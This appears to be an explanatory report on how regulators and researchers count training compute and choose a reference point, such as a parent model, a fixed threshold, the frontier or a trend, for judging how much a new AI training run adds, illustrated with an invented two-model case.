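# Measuring a new AI training run against an agreed reference: compute, capability and the choice of baseline

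## What is measured, and against what

A training run is one continuous effort of computation that produces an AI model or changes an existing one. Under some laws, and a growing number of proposals, a developer may have to notify a regulator of a run, test the model again, obtain a licence, wait, or stop. Which duty applies often depends on how much the new run adds to what already exists. Measuring this requires an agreed reference, such as an older model, a fixed quantity, the state of the field on some date, or a past trend. The increment is the difference or ratio between the new run and the reference.

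### Training runs and the operations in them

A model is a large collection of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement. Training adjusts these numbers. A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pre-training, the large first stage, the model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training program then adjusts the parameters slightly so that the token that actually came next would have had a higher probability, and repeats this with more text. Even small models are trained on a great deal of text. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how the Commission interprets the European Union's AI Act, list a model with 1.7 billion parameters and 36 trillion training tokens.

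Post-training covers what the developer does to the model afterwards. In fine-tuning, the developer continues training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the parameters are adjusted to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, says in the company's *Perplexity and Intelligence* that the first stage creates a general ability and post-training draws out what is latent in it, though he adds that newer methods can blur the line between the two.

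A computer trains a model by doing arithmetic. One FLOP, or floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. Training compute is the number of these operations in the whole run. It is easy to confuse with a machine's speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of an Nvidia A100 processor, which at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9×10^20 FLOP in a week. A run of 2×10^26 FLOP would therefore take roughly a million of these processors a week at full speed.

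### Why compute stands in for capability

Regulators care about what a model can do. A count of the operations used in training does not measure that, but they use it for fairly practical reasons. Compute combines the size of the model and the amount of training data in one number. The developer knows that number roughly before training starts, because it has to reserve the machines, whereas nobody can test the model until it exists. Heim and Koessler add that the companies that rent out the machines could verify the figure without seeing the model or its data. Under the AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and the developer may try to rebut the presumption.

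The empirical ground for all this is a family of regularities that researchers call scaling laws. In its simplest form the law is

L(C) = E + kC^(−a)

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, and L is the loss, the model's average prediction error per token on text held out of training. Lower loss is better. Because text is never fully predictable, some error would remain however much compute the developer used, and E is that minimum. The positive constant k sets how far the loss is above E, and the exponent a, a small positive number, sets how quickly the loss falls as compute grows. Researchers estimate E, k and a from runs of different sizes, and the estimates hold for one kind of model, one training method and one body of text. A better algorithm changes the constants. E is the least certain of the three, and OpenAI says it does not know the inherent entropy of its own test data, which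 is what E represents.

The formula also explains why people who work with compute think in ratios. Multiplying C by r multiplies the error above the floor, L − E, by r^(−a), whatever the starting point. With an illustrative a of 0.05, a tenfold increase in compute cuts the error above the floor by about 11%, whether the increase runs from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP or from 10^25 to 10^26. The effect of adding a fixed amount of compute, however, depends on the starting point. Adding 10^25 FLOP to a run of 10^25 removes 3.4% of the error above the floor, while adding it to a run of 10^26 removes about 0.5%. Logarithms turn equal ratios into equal steps, so the logarithm of L − E plotted against the logarithm of C is a straight line with slope −a.

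Growth in compute also makes an allowance fixed in FLOP outdated quickly. Compute in notable training runs grew about fourfold a year from 2010 to the end of 2023, according to Heim and Koessler. At that pace, an amount equal to a whole leading run in one year would be a sixty-fourth of a leading run three years later. But a regulator who mainly wants to spare small companies still has good reason to look at plain amounts, because cost rises roughly in proportion to compute. The same paper puts a run of 10^25 FLOP at $7 million and one of 10^26 FLOP at $70 million, on optimistic rental prices.

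Heim and Koessler favour compute thresholds but conclude that compute is a very crude proxy for risk, good enough to identify models that deserve a closer look but not to decide what should happen to them. In their account, compute correlates with loss, loss with capability, and capability with risk, but each correlation is loose. On some tasks, performance fell as models grew before it improved, and some abilities seemed to appear suddenly while loss fell smoothly. Risk also depends on who uses the model and how well society can defend itself.

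### Four choices behind every increment

Any claim about how much one training run adds over another depends on four choices: the unit, the counting boundary, the reference and the rule of comparison. If two people report different increments for the same pair of models, they may have made different choices.

A training run can be measured in FLOP (a count of computing operations), "effective compute" (FLOP adjusted for better algorithms), prediction error such as pre-training loss, or points on a capability index, which is a single score estimated from a model's results on many tests. These measures do not always move together. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated that among open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, index scores rose over time even when pre-training loss was the same. They rose at 52% of the speed of the best open-weight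 models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). Pre-training loss alone would not show this improvement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commentator from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, who thinks that a very large part of the recent acceleration comes from more efficient use of compute. A FLOP count would not measure that part.

A counting boundary determines which computation belongs to the run. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning usually took around 1% as much compute. That argument was reasonable in 2024, but it doesn't hold for any model whose developer uses a lot of compute for reinforcement learning. For systemic risk, by contrast, the European Commission asks developers to count, as a general rule, all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

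The reference may be the parent model (the existing model the developer built on), the developer's last release, the frontier on a given date (the most capable models or the largest runs at that time), or a number written into law. A modification that uses 4×10^24 FLOP adds 40% to the compute of a parent trained with 10^25 FLOP, but 4% if the parent was trained with 10^26 FLOP.

The rule of comparison can be a difference (the new value minus the old), a ratio (the new divided by the old) or a rate (the change divided by the time it took). The unit limits which of these makes sense. Compute has a true zero, so "a third more" is meaningful. The zero of a capability index is usually a convention, as on the Celsius scale, so a gain can be meaningful in points but not as a percentage.

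One rule already in use illustrates all four choices. Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model normally becomes the provider of a new model, with a provider's legal duties, if the modification took more than a third of the original model's training compute. The unit is FLOP, the boundary includes the compute used for the modification, the reference is the original model, and the rule of comparison is a ratio. The Commission's reason for using a ratio is that training on a fixed amount of new data takes more compute on a large model than on a small one, roughly in proportion to the number of parameters, so a limit in plain FLOP would catch modest changes to large models and miss drastic changes to small ones. The Commission expects a modification above the one-third threshold to change the model significantly, but it gives no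 measurements to support one third over a quarter or a half.

### Three questions a measurement may have to settle

Officials may want to measure a model's increment over the agreed reference to decide whether the model legally counts as new, whether it needs retesting, or whether progress is faster than agreed. A figure produced for one of these decisions can be misleading when used for another.

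On the legal question, the answer in Europe depends on who did the work. The European Commission treats everything that a provider does to its own model after the start of the large pre-training run as part of the life of the same model. The one-third rule is for other companies. A developer could thus spend more compute on reinforcement learning than it spent on pre-training and still have, in the Commission's eyes, the model it began with. (The guidelines do not bind developers, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act with authority.)

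Providers of models with systemic risk must assess that risk throughout the model's life, even when a modified version legally counts as the same model. Heim and Koessler would repeat capability tests periodically, and also when an enhanced version amounts to a new model family, because a full set of tests for every fine-tuned version would be extremely burdensome. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, wants more frequent checks, with companies assessing risks each time they begin to train a new frontier model or to use one internally. The important question for testing is whether the new version can do something dangerous that the old one could not, and a small amount of compute may be enough to make that possible. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that improvements after pre-training can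 be equivalent to as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute.

Measuring speed requires two models, their dates, and an agreed trend to compare them with. The answer can differ from the answers to the other two questions. An entirely new model may be right on trend. A developer that updates an old model every few weeks may be well ahead of the trend, even if each update alone is too small to count as a new model or require a new test.

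All three became pressing in 2026. The EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In September, Amodei called for pacing, the deliberate slowing of capability gains, in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). In November, OpenAI published a proposal for common limits based partly on prediction loss.

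### An invented case

The later sections base their calculations on one hypothetical example, so that the effects of each choice can be compared. A developer trained Model A with 2×10^26 FLOP. Model B starts from A's parameters and goes through a further stage of reinforcement learning. For that stage, B's developer also used a model to generate synthetic training data. It tried several branches (alternative continuations of the training) and discarded them. Both models have scores on the same capability index, and B's score came four months after A's.

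| Item | Value |
|---|---|
| Training compute of Model A | 2×10^26 FLOP |
| Reinforcement learning that turned A into B | 6×10^25 FLOP |
| Generating synthetic data for B | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| Discarded branches in the work on B | 4×10^25 FLOP |
| Capability index, Model A | 155 |
| Capability index, Model B, four months later | 160 |

The case does not specify whether the same company built both models, because that fact alone can determine whether B is a new model under the European guidelines.

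## Counting the computation in a training run

Developers estimate the FLOP in a training run either from the model's design and the amount of training data, or from the chips used and how long they ran. The two methods usually agree to within a factor of two on the same run. Larger differences, which can reach a factor of ten, come from disagreements about which computation to include.

### Estimating from the model's design

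For most language models, the training compute C is roughly

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the number of operations that the computer performs for each parameter and each token. To make the model's prediction (the forward pass), it multiplies the parameter by a number and adds the result to a running total, which makes two operations. To work out how the parameter should change (the backward pass), it needs about four more. The European Commission gives the example of a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is 6 × 3.8×10^9 × 3.3×10^12, or about 7.5×10^22 FLOP.

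The formula leaves out some computation, mainly in attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others in the text. Attention takes more computation on longer texts. *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, compared the formula with a detailed count for Meta's 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. The formula gave 3.8×10^25 FLOP, about 6% less than the detailed count of 4.06×10^25. But only about 5% of that model's training used very long texts, and the gap would be wider for a model trained mostly on them.

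Using the wrong P causes much larger errors. A mixture-of-experts model has many groups of parameters but uses only a few of them for each token, so P has to be the number of active parameters. If a model had a trillion parameters and used 50 billion per token, putting the full trillion into the formula would overstate its compute twentyfold. Fine-tuning can also need a correction, because developers sometimes freeze part of the model. A frozen parameter takes about four operations per token instead of six, because the computer doesn't calculate an update for it.

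### Estimating from the hardware

The other formula needs no knowledge of the model:

C = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the manufacturer's figure for its FLOP per second. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed that the training achieves. In the Commission's example, a language model with 1 billion parameters took 370,000 chip-hours to train on Nvidia H100 processors, which have a peak speed of 989×10^12 FLOP per second. At 50% utilisation, the training used 370,000 × 3,600 × 989×10^12 × 0.5, or about 6.6×10^23 FLOP (the Commission writes 6.5×10^23).

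The 50% assumption looks poor here. According to the design-based formula, 6.6×10^23 FLOP would be enough to train a model of that size on 110 trillion tokens, three times as many as any other language model on the Commission's list used. It seems more likely that the chips ran at far less than half their peak speed, or that some of the hours went to other work.

Erben and colleagues put utilisation in language-model training at 20% to 60%. Utilisation is below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data from memory, and some calculations cannot start until others have finished. So someone who knows how many chips a developer used and for how long, but not their utilisation, could misjudge the amount of computation by a factor of three.

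Peak speed also depends on the number format. A computer can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving typically doubles the operations a chip can perform per second. Using the 16-bit peak speed for an 8-bit run would therefore miss half of the computation. Once the operations are known, the Commission, Erben and colleagues, and the Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute (2024) all count them equally, whatever their precision. Erben and colleagues point out that models trained with the same number of operations in different formats perform almost equally well. For models with one-bit parameters, however, they would lower the 6 in the formula to as little as 0.16, a figure they derive from energy use rather than a count of operations.

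Recomputation is another source of error. To save memory, developers often have the computer discard intermediate results from the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. Repeating the entire forward pass adds two operations to the usual six, so the chips do a third more work for the same model. The Commission and the Frontier Model Forum both exclude this extra work, the Forum because it doesn't make the model more capable. A hardware-based estimate also excludes it if the developer calculates utilisation from the number of tokens processed per second, as Erben and colleagues do, but includes it if utilisation is based on how busy the chips were.

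For 23 models with both hardware-based and design-based estimates, Erben and colleagues found that the two differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with a wide spread. They propose that developers report both estimates and take the geometric mean. (Their annex uses the harmonic mean instead, which changes the result by about 1% in a typical case.) A large gap between the estimates would give a regulator a reason to ask questions. If regulators could use only one, Erben and colleagues would prefer the hardware-based estimate, since it keeps the model's design and the size of its training data secret. The Forum considers the design-based method more precise. The Commission lets the developer choose, provided that the estimate is, in the developer's best judgement, accurate to within 30%.

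A 30% margin of error is tolerable for deciding whether a run exceeds 10^25 FLOP, unless the run is close to that threshold, but it is a serious problem for measuring the compute added to an existing model. In the invented case, 30% of Model A's compute is 6×10^25 FLOP, as much as all the reinforcement learning that turned A into B. If an official subtracted A's total from B's, an error of that size in A's total alone could make the result anything from zero to twice the true figure. The developer therefore needs to measure the new computation separately.

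### Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

In 2024, Heim and Koessler argued for counting pre-training compute alone, partly because fine-tuning uses little compute by comparison. The largest share that they knew of was about 14% of pre-training compute, apart from a small robotics model at 200%. They also argued that researchers had fitted the scaling laws to pre-training compute, so there was no empirical basis for a rule about the sum of pre-training and everything after it. Their other reason was that developers fine-tune the same model many times, often in different companies, so measuring every version again would burden them all.

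The point about size is now outdated. Reasoning training uses reinforcement learning and other methods to improve a model's step-by-step problem-solving. In a 2025 article with writers from Google DeepMind, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that compute for this training had grown roughly tenfold every three to five months. Pre-training compute was growing four- to fivefold a year. At those rates, reasoning training that began at a tenth of pre-training compute would catch up within four to seven months. Growth that fast can't continue for long once reasoning training takes up most of a developer's machines, but by then it would no longer be negligible.

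Epoch also argued that a FLOP of reasoning training adds more capability than a FLOP of pre-training. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 48% on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions, and its reasoning model o1 scored 77%, probably with less than 10% more training compute. That percentage and the assumption that o1 was built on GPT-4o are both Epoch's guesses, and part of the gain came from o1 generating more reasoning before it answered. Still, if Epoch is roughly right, adding the two kinds of compute is also unsatisfactory, because the sum treats them as interchangeable. Heim and Koessler's point about scaling laws therefore holds up better than their point about size.

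Reinforcement learning also involves rollouts, the model's attempts at the tasks. Generating an attempt takes only forward passes, about two operations per parameter per token, while training on it takes the usual six. If the developer trains on every attempt, generation accounts for a quarter of the computation. If it trains on one in ten, generation accounts for more than three quarters. AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4×10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to learn from it, so a count that left out the self-play would miss more than 99% of the computation.

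Erben and colleagues count any computation that directly changes the final model's parameters or produces training material that depends on the model's current state, which includes rollouts. AlphaGo Zero's games count because they suited the program as it was when it played them and would be much less useful for training a different one. The Commission's general rule, which covers all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, should include rollouts too. But the Commission doesn't require developers to count the training of reward models, the separate models that score the attempts. Epoch thinks this kind of omission matters, and notes that OpenAI's researchers partly credited reward models and a "universal verifier" for their gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

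### Synthetic data and teacher models

A developer can also use one model to write training data for another, which can take a lot of computation. Epoch estimates that generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, though it calls phi-4 a relatively extreme example. If the data is not public, the Commission counts the forward passes that produced it. This includes rejected data, so a developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10 has to count all 100. Public synthetic data is exempt because a developer may not be able to distinguish it from other data on the internet.

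Erben and colleagues would leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data that other developers could reuse, whether or not the data is public. They don't want the count to depend on whether a company generated its data or bought it, and they doubt that an auditor could tell which parts of a dataset came from a model. They acknowledge that the AI Act favors counting this compute. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, would count it whether the developer generated the data or bought it, using a reasonable estimate if the seller does not disclose the amount. The first of their seven principles is that a developer should count everything it spent on a project.

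Distillation is harder to account for. The developer trains a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which involves three computations: training the teacher, running it to produce material for the student, and training the student. According to Epoch, an early student model, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. If the count includes only the student's own training, it can be very low even for a very capable model.

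The Commission leaves out the teacher's training. So do Erben and colleagues, although they count the computation the teacher uses to produce answers for the student. Casper and colleagues would include the teacher's training. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of under $6 million, excluding the cost of DeepSeek-R1, the model that V3 had learned from. But one teacher can have many students, and counting its full training for each of them would count the same operations many times. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest that regulators instead allow for a saving of up to about tenfold, so a student trained with 2×10^24 FLOP might be treated like an ordinary model trained with 2×10^25. That avoids dividing up the teacher's compute, but a single multiplier for such varied methods is bound to be rough.

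### Discarded work and borrowed models

Developers often train several branches of a model and keep one. The Forum would not count the compute used for the discarded branches, because the final model does not explicitly include information from them. Erben and colleagues agree, and compare discarded branches to earlier research that everyone in the field draws on. The Commission exempts compute that helped only through lessons people learned, such as compute used for exploratory research and failed experiments with synthetic data, but it does not mention branches.

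Casper and colleagues object that developers train, test and retrain until they are satisfied, or train several models and pick the best. The final model is good partly because its developer had others to choose from. The Commission's rule on synthetic data supports them. It counts all 100 samples because the developer needed them to find the best 10. The same reasoning suggests counting all ten branches when the developer needed them to find the best one. It is less clear how to count basic research. Casper and colleagues accept that a company's projects are never completely separate, and that some ambiguity about which work belongs to which model is unavoidable.

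A run that a developer abandons raises the same issue as a discarded branch. Breakdowns during a run matter much less. Chips failed about every three hours while Meta was training Llama 3, but this lowered utilisation by only about 1%, according to an estimate that Erben and colleagues cite.

Casper and colleagues would exempt open models and datasets that a developer gets free from others, partly because the compute that went into them may be unknown and partly because everyone else can use them too. They suggest that regulators might still count anything the same developer released openly in the six months before the project began, so that a company couldn't publish its half-finished model, download it again and start counting from zero. The Commission is stricter and tells developers to include the compute behind any existing parameters that they build into a new model.

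Counting rules can differ most when a developer combines models. Suppose a developer joins ten models, each trained with 10^25 FLOP, into one mixture-of-experts model. The Commission's rule gives a total of 10^26 FLOP before any further training. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest of the ten, which gives 10^25 FLOP. They think joining existing models mostly reuses abilities the models already have, but they admit that developers could hide compute this way.

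| Computation | Frontier Model Forum | Casper and colleagues | European Commission | Erben and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts in reinforcement learning | No specific rule | Count | Count, under the general rule | Count |
| Private synthetic data | No specific rule | Count | Count, including rejected samples | Leave out if reusable |
| Training a teacher model | No specific rule | Count, unless it is another developer's open model | Leave out | Leave out |
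| Discarded branches | Leave out | Count | Leave out if people only learned from them | Leave out |
| Recomputation to save memory | Leave out | Count | Leave out | Depends on how utilisation is defined |

### Gaming and burden

Casper and colleagues think the Forum's exclusions would create loopholes. Once legal duties depend on a number, a developer has a reason to move work into whatever category doesn't count. They would require an itemised report that auditors can check, with a justification for every estimate and exemption. They would also set a separate threshold for spending, because cost doesn't always rise with compute. Generating data with a model takes a lot of compute but costs much less than paying people to write it, which takes none. A developer might switch between these two sources to stay under one threshold, but would find it harder to stay under both.

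The Forum is more worried about the burden on developers. A developer can make many variants of one pre-trained model, and assessing each of them would be very expensive and reveal little. The Forum therefore proposes that a developer report only the best variant of each model in a fixed period, such as six months. It would also allow approximations that change the total by less than 5%.

Erben and colleagues go further and would let developers skip detailed tracking of techniques that together use less than 20% of the training compute, unless the regulator asks for it. They reason that compute thresholds are usually a factor of ten apart, so an error of 20% rarely matters. This is sensible for thresholds but not for increments. If Model B's total is 2.6×10^26 FLOP, 20% of it is 5.2×10^25, nearly as much as the whole reinforcement-learning stage. A small amount of compute can also have a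 real effect. Erben and colleagues cite Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. One late training stage used about 5×10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the original model's compute, and raised the average test score from 58.2 to 61.2.

Casper and colleagues would let developers leave out computation used only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests, so that the rules don't discourage this work. Erben and colleagues would count safety training like any other training, because it is often hard to separate from training that makes a model more capable. Casper and colleagues recognize this difficulty and would require the developer to prove that the safety work didn't make the model more capable. They conflict less over testing, since the Commission also exempts evaluations that don't improve the model.

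Exempting individual techniques might also require a developer to run exempt work on separate machines, because records of chip use show how much computation took place but not what it was for. Erben and colleagues advise against such exemptions for this reason, but their own exclusions, which include synthetic data and discarded branches, would cause the same problem.

The itemised report is probably the most useful of these proposals for measuring increments. If a developer reports only a single total, everyone has to use the boundary the developer chose. If the developer lists reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded branches separately, a regulator can choose the boundary that suits the decision and apply the same one to an older model.

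No count of training compute can capture every improvement in a model's capability, because developers can also give a finished model better tools or let it compute for longer each time it answers. Epoch cites Claude Code, a program that gives Anthropic's model access to external tools and makes it a much better coding assistant without further training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using a hundred to a thousand times more compute than is optimal when the model answers can usually make up for about a hundredfold reduction in training compute. They want regulators to consider the compute used for answering too, but nobody can know the amount when training begins because it depends on how people use the model.

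### What the laws count

The EU's AI Act refers to the "cumulative" amount of computation used in training. Recital 111, an explanatory paragraph at the start of the Act, extends this to activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model" before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. The Commission uses this broad meaning to decide whether a model presents systemic risk. For other general-purpose models, it counts only the compute that directly contributes to changing the parameters, so a developer can have two correct figures for the same model.

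California's law on frontier models, SB 53, applies above 10^26 operations. According to the law firm Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), the count covers the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. This settles the dispute over whether to include post-training: it counts. Orrick does not list synthetic data or discarded branches, and whether they belong to a training run or a modification is debatable.

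New York at first treated distillation differently. The RAISE Act, as the governor signed it in December 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered models distilled from them if the distillation used more than $5 million of compute, as Skadden's *New York Enacts AI Transparency Law* (2026) explains. This avoided the question of how to count the teacher's compute, because whether the law covered a student depended on the model it was distilled from and the cost of the distillation, not on the student's own FLOP.

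That clause may not be in the final law. The governor signed an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final definition of covered models conforms to California's. Orrick's summary of the California definition contains nothing about distillation. If New York copied that definition in full, a student model counts only if its own training exceeds 10^26 operations.

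SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have treated further training as a separate trigger. It would have covered any model that a developer made by using at least 3×10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, to fine-tune an already covered model. Pistillo and Villalobos instead proposed a relative limit for the United States, under which fine-tuning would count once it exceeded 15% of the original training compute. They chose 15% because they found a statistically significant performance improvement of about 2% once fine-tuning reached 14.4%. Model B's reinforcement learning comes to 30% of A's compute, so it would count under their rule.

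### Model B under three boundaries

The table adds up Model B's figures from the invented case in three ways, assuming that the reinforcement learning figure includes rollouts and that the synthetic data is private but reusable.

| Boundary | What counts | New compute | Share of A's 2×10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Reinforcement learning | 6×10^25 FLOP | 30% |
| Middle | Reinforcement learning and synthetic data | 9×10^25 FLOP | 45% |
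| Wide | Reinforcement learning, synthetic data and discarded branches | 1.3×10^26 FLOP | 65% |

Erben and colleagues would arrive at the narrow figure. The Commission's reading of Recital 111 gives the middle one, and Casper and colleagues' principles give the wide one. Heim and Koessler's 2024 rule would give zero, because B involved no new pre-training.

The choice between the three does not matter for California's threshold, because A was above 10^26 FLOP before anyone began work on B. But it can change the size of the increment by more than a factor of two. It can also change a legal result, because 30% is below the one-third mark that the Commission uses for modified models, while 45% and 65% are above it.

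The percentages in the table are right only if A's total is 2×10^26 FLOP under every boundary, which is unlikely. A's developer probably also generated data and ran branches that it later discarded. If that work took another 10^26 FLOP, A's total under the wide boundary would be 3×10^26, and B's new computation would be 43% of it rather than 65%. Comparing B's wide count with A's narrow one would then overstate the increment by half.

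## Choosing the reference

The reinforcement learning that turned Model A into Model B took 6×10^25 FLOP. That is 30% of A's training compute and six times the European threshold for presumed systemic risk. If another developer had just finished the world's largest run, at 10^27 FLOP, the reinforcement learning would be only 6% of that run. A regulator has to decide which comparison to use, and the choice affects what information the regulator needs, how quickly the rule goes out of date and which developers it burdens.

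### Fixed numbers of FLOP

A fixed number is the easiest reference to use, because a developer needs to know only its own model's compute. The European Commission expects developers to estimate a model's total compute before the large pre-training run starts, and to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed 10^25 FLOP. A developer whose estimate is below that threshold has to keep checking the total throughout the model's life.

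A fixed compute threshold goes out of date as training runs grow. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed such thresholds by the end of 2028. In April 2025, about 30 publicly available models had been trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, and two with more than 10^26. The United States set 10^26 FLOP as the threshold for "controlled models" in its AI Diffusion Framework of January 2025, which it has since rescinded.

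The forecast starts from the total compute the world will use for AI. Kumar and Manning assumed that this would grow about 4.1-fold a year, and that 40% of it would go to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They then divided the training compute among models of different sizes. Between 2017 and 2023, models in one size class had together received about ten times as much compute as models a tenth of their size, so models within a factor of ten of the year's largest took about 90% of the total. To set the size of the largest model, they assumed it would take between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. They ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities.

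| Median forecast (90% interval) | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models above 10^25 FLOP, running total | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 117 (76–201) | 165 (103–306) |
| Models above 10^26 FLOP, running total | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 47 (27–81) | 81 (45–148) |
| New models within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 16 (7–31) | 15 (7–35) |

Kumar and Manning tested their method by "predicting" the counts for 2020 to 2023. Every actual count fell inside the 90% interval, but they had fitted the method to data that included those years, which weakens the test. The forecast is also likely to be low because it relies on Epoch AI's database of notable models, which leaves out many less prominent ones. The intervals do not allow for that omission. The number of models that a regulator has to supervise could also differ from the forecast, since some models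 will be available only in China and modified versions of others may count separately.

Even so, the number of models above a fixed threshold is very likely to grow. An office set up to supervise 30 models would probably have more than 100 above the same threshold by the end of 2028. Kumar and Manning suggest that governments either hire more staff and lighten the duties for less risky models, or take some models out of scope. The Commission has the power to change the 10^25 threshold. It has already raised another threshold, the amount of compute above which it normally considers a model to be general-purpose, from 10^22 FLOP in the draft guidelines of April 2025 to 10^23 in the final version. It did so because the smaller models among its examples had come from universities and other non-commercial groups.

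A fixed compute threshold favours small developers at first, since only the richest companies can afford training runs above it. As computing gets cheaper, the same threshold applies to smaller and smaller companies.

### The largest run to date

A threshold can instead move with the frontier. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator looks up the largest existing model every three months. For the next three months, the rules apply to any new model trained with at least a tenth of that model's compute. The median forecast for this kind of threshold, shown in the last row of the table, stays at 14 to 16 new models a year. The median is 6 to 8 if the cut-off is about a third of the largest run's compute, and 20 to 24 if the cut-off is about a thirtieth.

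These numbers suit a small regulator. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which is about what the factor of ten would give. Although the median is steady, the actual number of models within a factor of ten of the largest varied a good deal from year to year. It was 7 in 2020, 19 in 2021, 16 in 2022 and 11 in 2023.

A moving threshold also depends on a number that usually only one company knows. Developers rarely publish the compute of their largest models, and the largest run may have produced an unreleased model. Outsiders must rely on estimates, like the 3.8×10^25 FLOP that Epoch's database gives for GPT-4o, the largest 2024 model it lists. If the estimate is too low, the threshold will be too, and the rules will cover more models than the regulator intended. A regulator that receives confidential reports could set the threshold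 more accurately, but it would have to publish it, and anyone could then multiply by ten to work out the leading developer's compute. Rounding the threshold would make that calculation slightly less precise.

This kind of threshold benefits followers. Suppose the largest run grows from 5×10^26 to 5×10^27 FLOP. The threshold rises from 5×10^25 to 5×10^26, and a new model with Model B's 2.6×10^26 FLOP is no longer covered, although it can do everything it could have done a month earlier. Kumar and Manning point out that whether this is acceptable depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or from being close to the frontier. If the worry is that a model could help someone build a weapon, a bigger model elsewhere does not make it safer. Only models near the frontier need close attention, however, if the worry is about abilities that nobody has seen before.

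The AI Act combines a moving reference with a fixed one. It defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, and the Commission expects that standard to rise over time. A developer whose model exceeds the fixed threshold of 10^25 FLOP has to notify the Commission, but exceeding it only creates a presumption that the model has such capabilities. A developer slightly above the threshold can argue that its model is far behind the frontier, and the Commission will consider how far the model exceeds the threshold, along with test scores and other evidence. The developer has to prove its case and carry out the duties in the meantime.

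The largest run to date is a poor reference for a rule meant to slow development. Suppose no run may exceed the largest previous one by more than 30%. Four developers who took turns, each training a run 30% larger than the last, would make the largest run almost 2.9 times as large without anyone breaking the rule. They wouldn't need to coordinate, because each new record would raise the limit for everyone else.

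### Dated snapshots and projected trends

Fixing the reference on a set date prevents this. If the largest run on 1 January was 5×10^26 FLOP and the limit is 30% above it, every developer can train runs of up to 6.5×10^26 FLOP that year, whatever the others do. The regulator has to establish only one figure and can take time to check it.

The snapshot still becomes outdated, and someone has to renew it. If the largest run grew fourfold each year, the snapshot would be a quarter of its size after one year. Developers would also have a reason to finish large runs shortly before a renewal, to raise the next limit. And the rule has to specify what happens if the original figure is wrong. Correcting it could put a developer in breach for a run that was legal when it began, while leaving it alone would reward whoever supplied the wrong number.

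A snapshot that records a single figure for the whole industry lets followers catch up with the leader. If it instead records each developer's own position on the date, and each may grow by a certain percentage from there, the leader stays ahead.

The AI Act already treats models differently depending on when they reached the European market. Developers of general-purpose models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply, while developers of newer models had to comply from the start. The Commission applies the later deadline to an older model throughout its life, including after its developer changes it. A company that kept improving a model from early 2025 therefore seems to keep the extra time, even if the model is now much more capable than a newcomer's.

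A reference based on a projected trend needs no renewal because it grows automatically, but it is difficult to decide how fast it should grow. Kumar and Manning had two estimates for the growth in AI compute: 3.4-fold a year, from another forecast, and 6.3-fold, from the database for 2017 to 2023. After three years, the lower rate gives a 39-fold increase and the higher one a 250-fold increase, so a limit based on the higher rate would be more than six times looser. Kumar and Manning gave the lower rate three times as much weight and acknowledged that this was subjective. A subjective weighting is fine in a forecast with wide intervals, but in a legal limit, developers would argue for the steepest defensible trend and those who wanted a slowdown would argue for the flattest. Most of the past data consists of outside estimates, so neither side could easily prove the other wrong.

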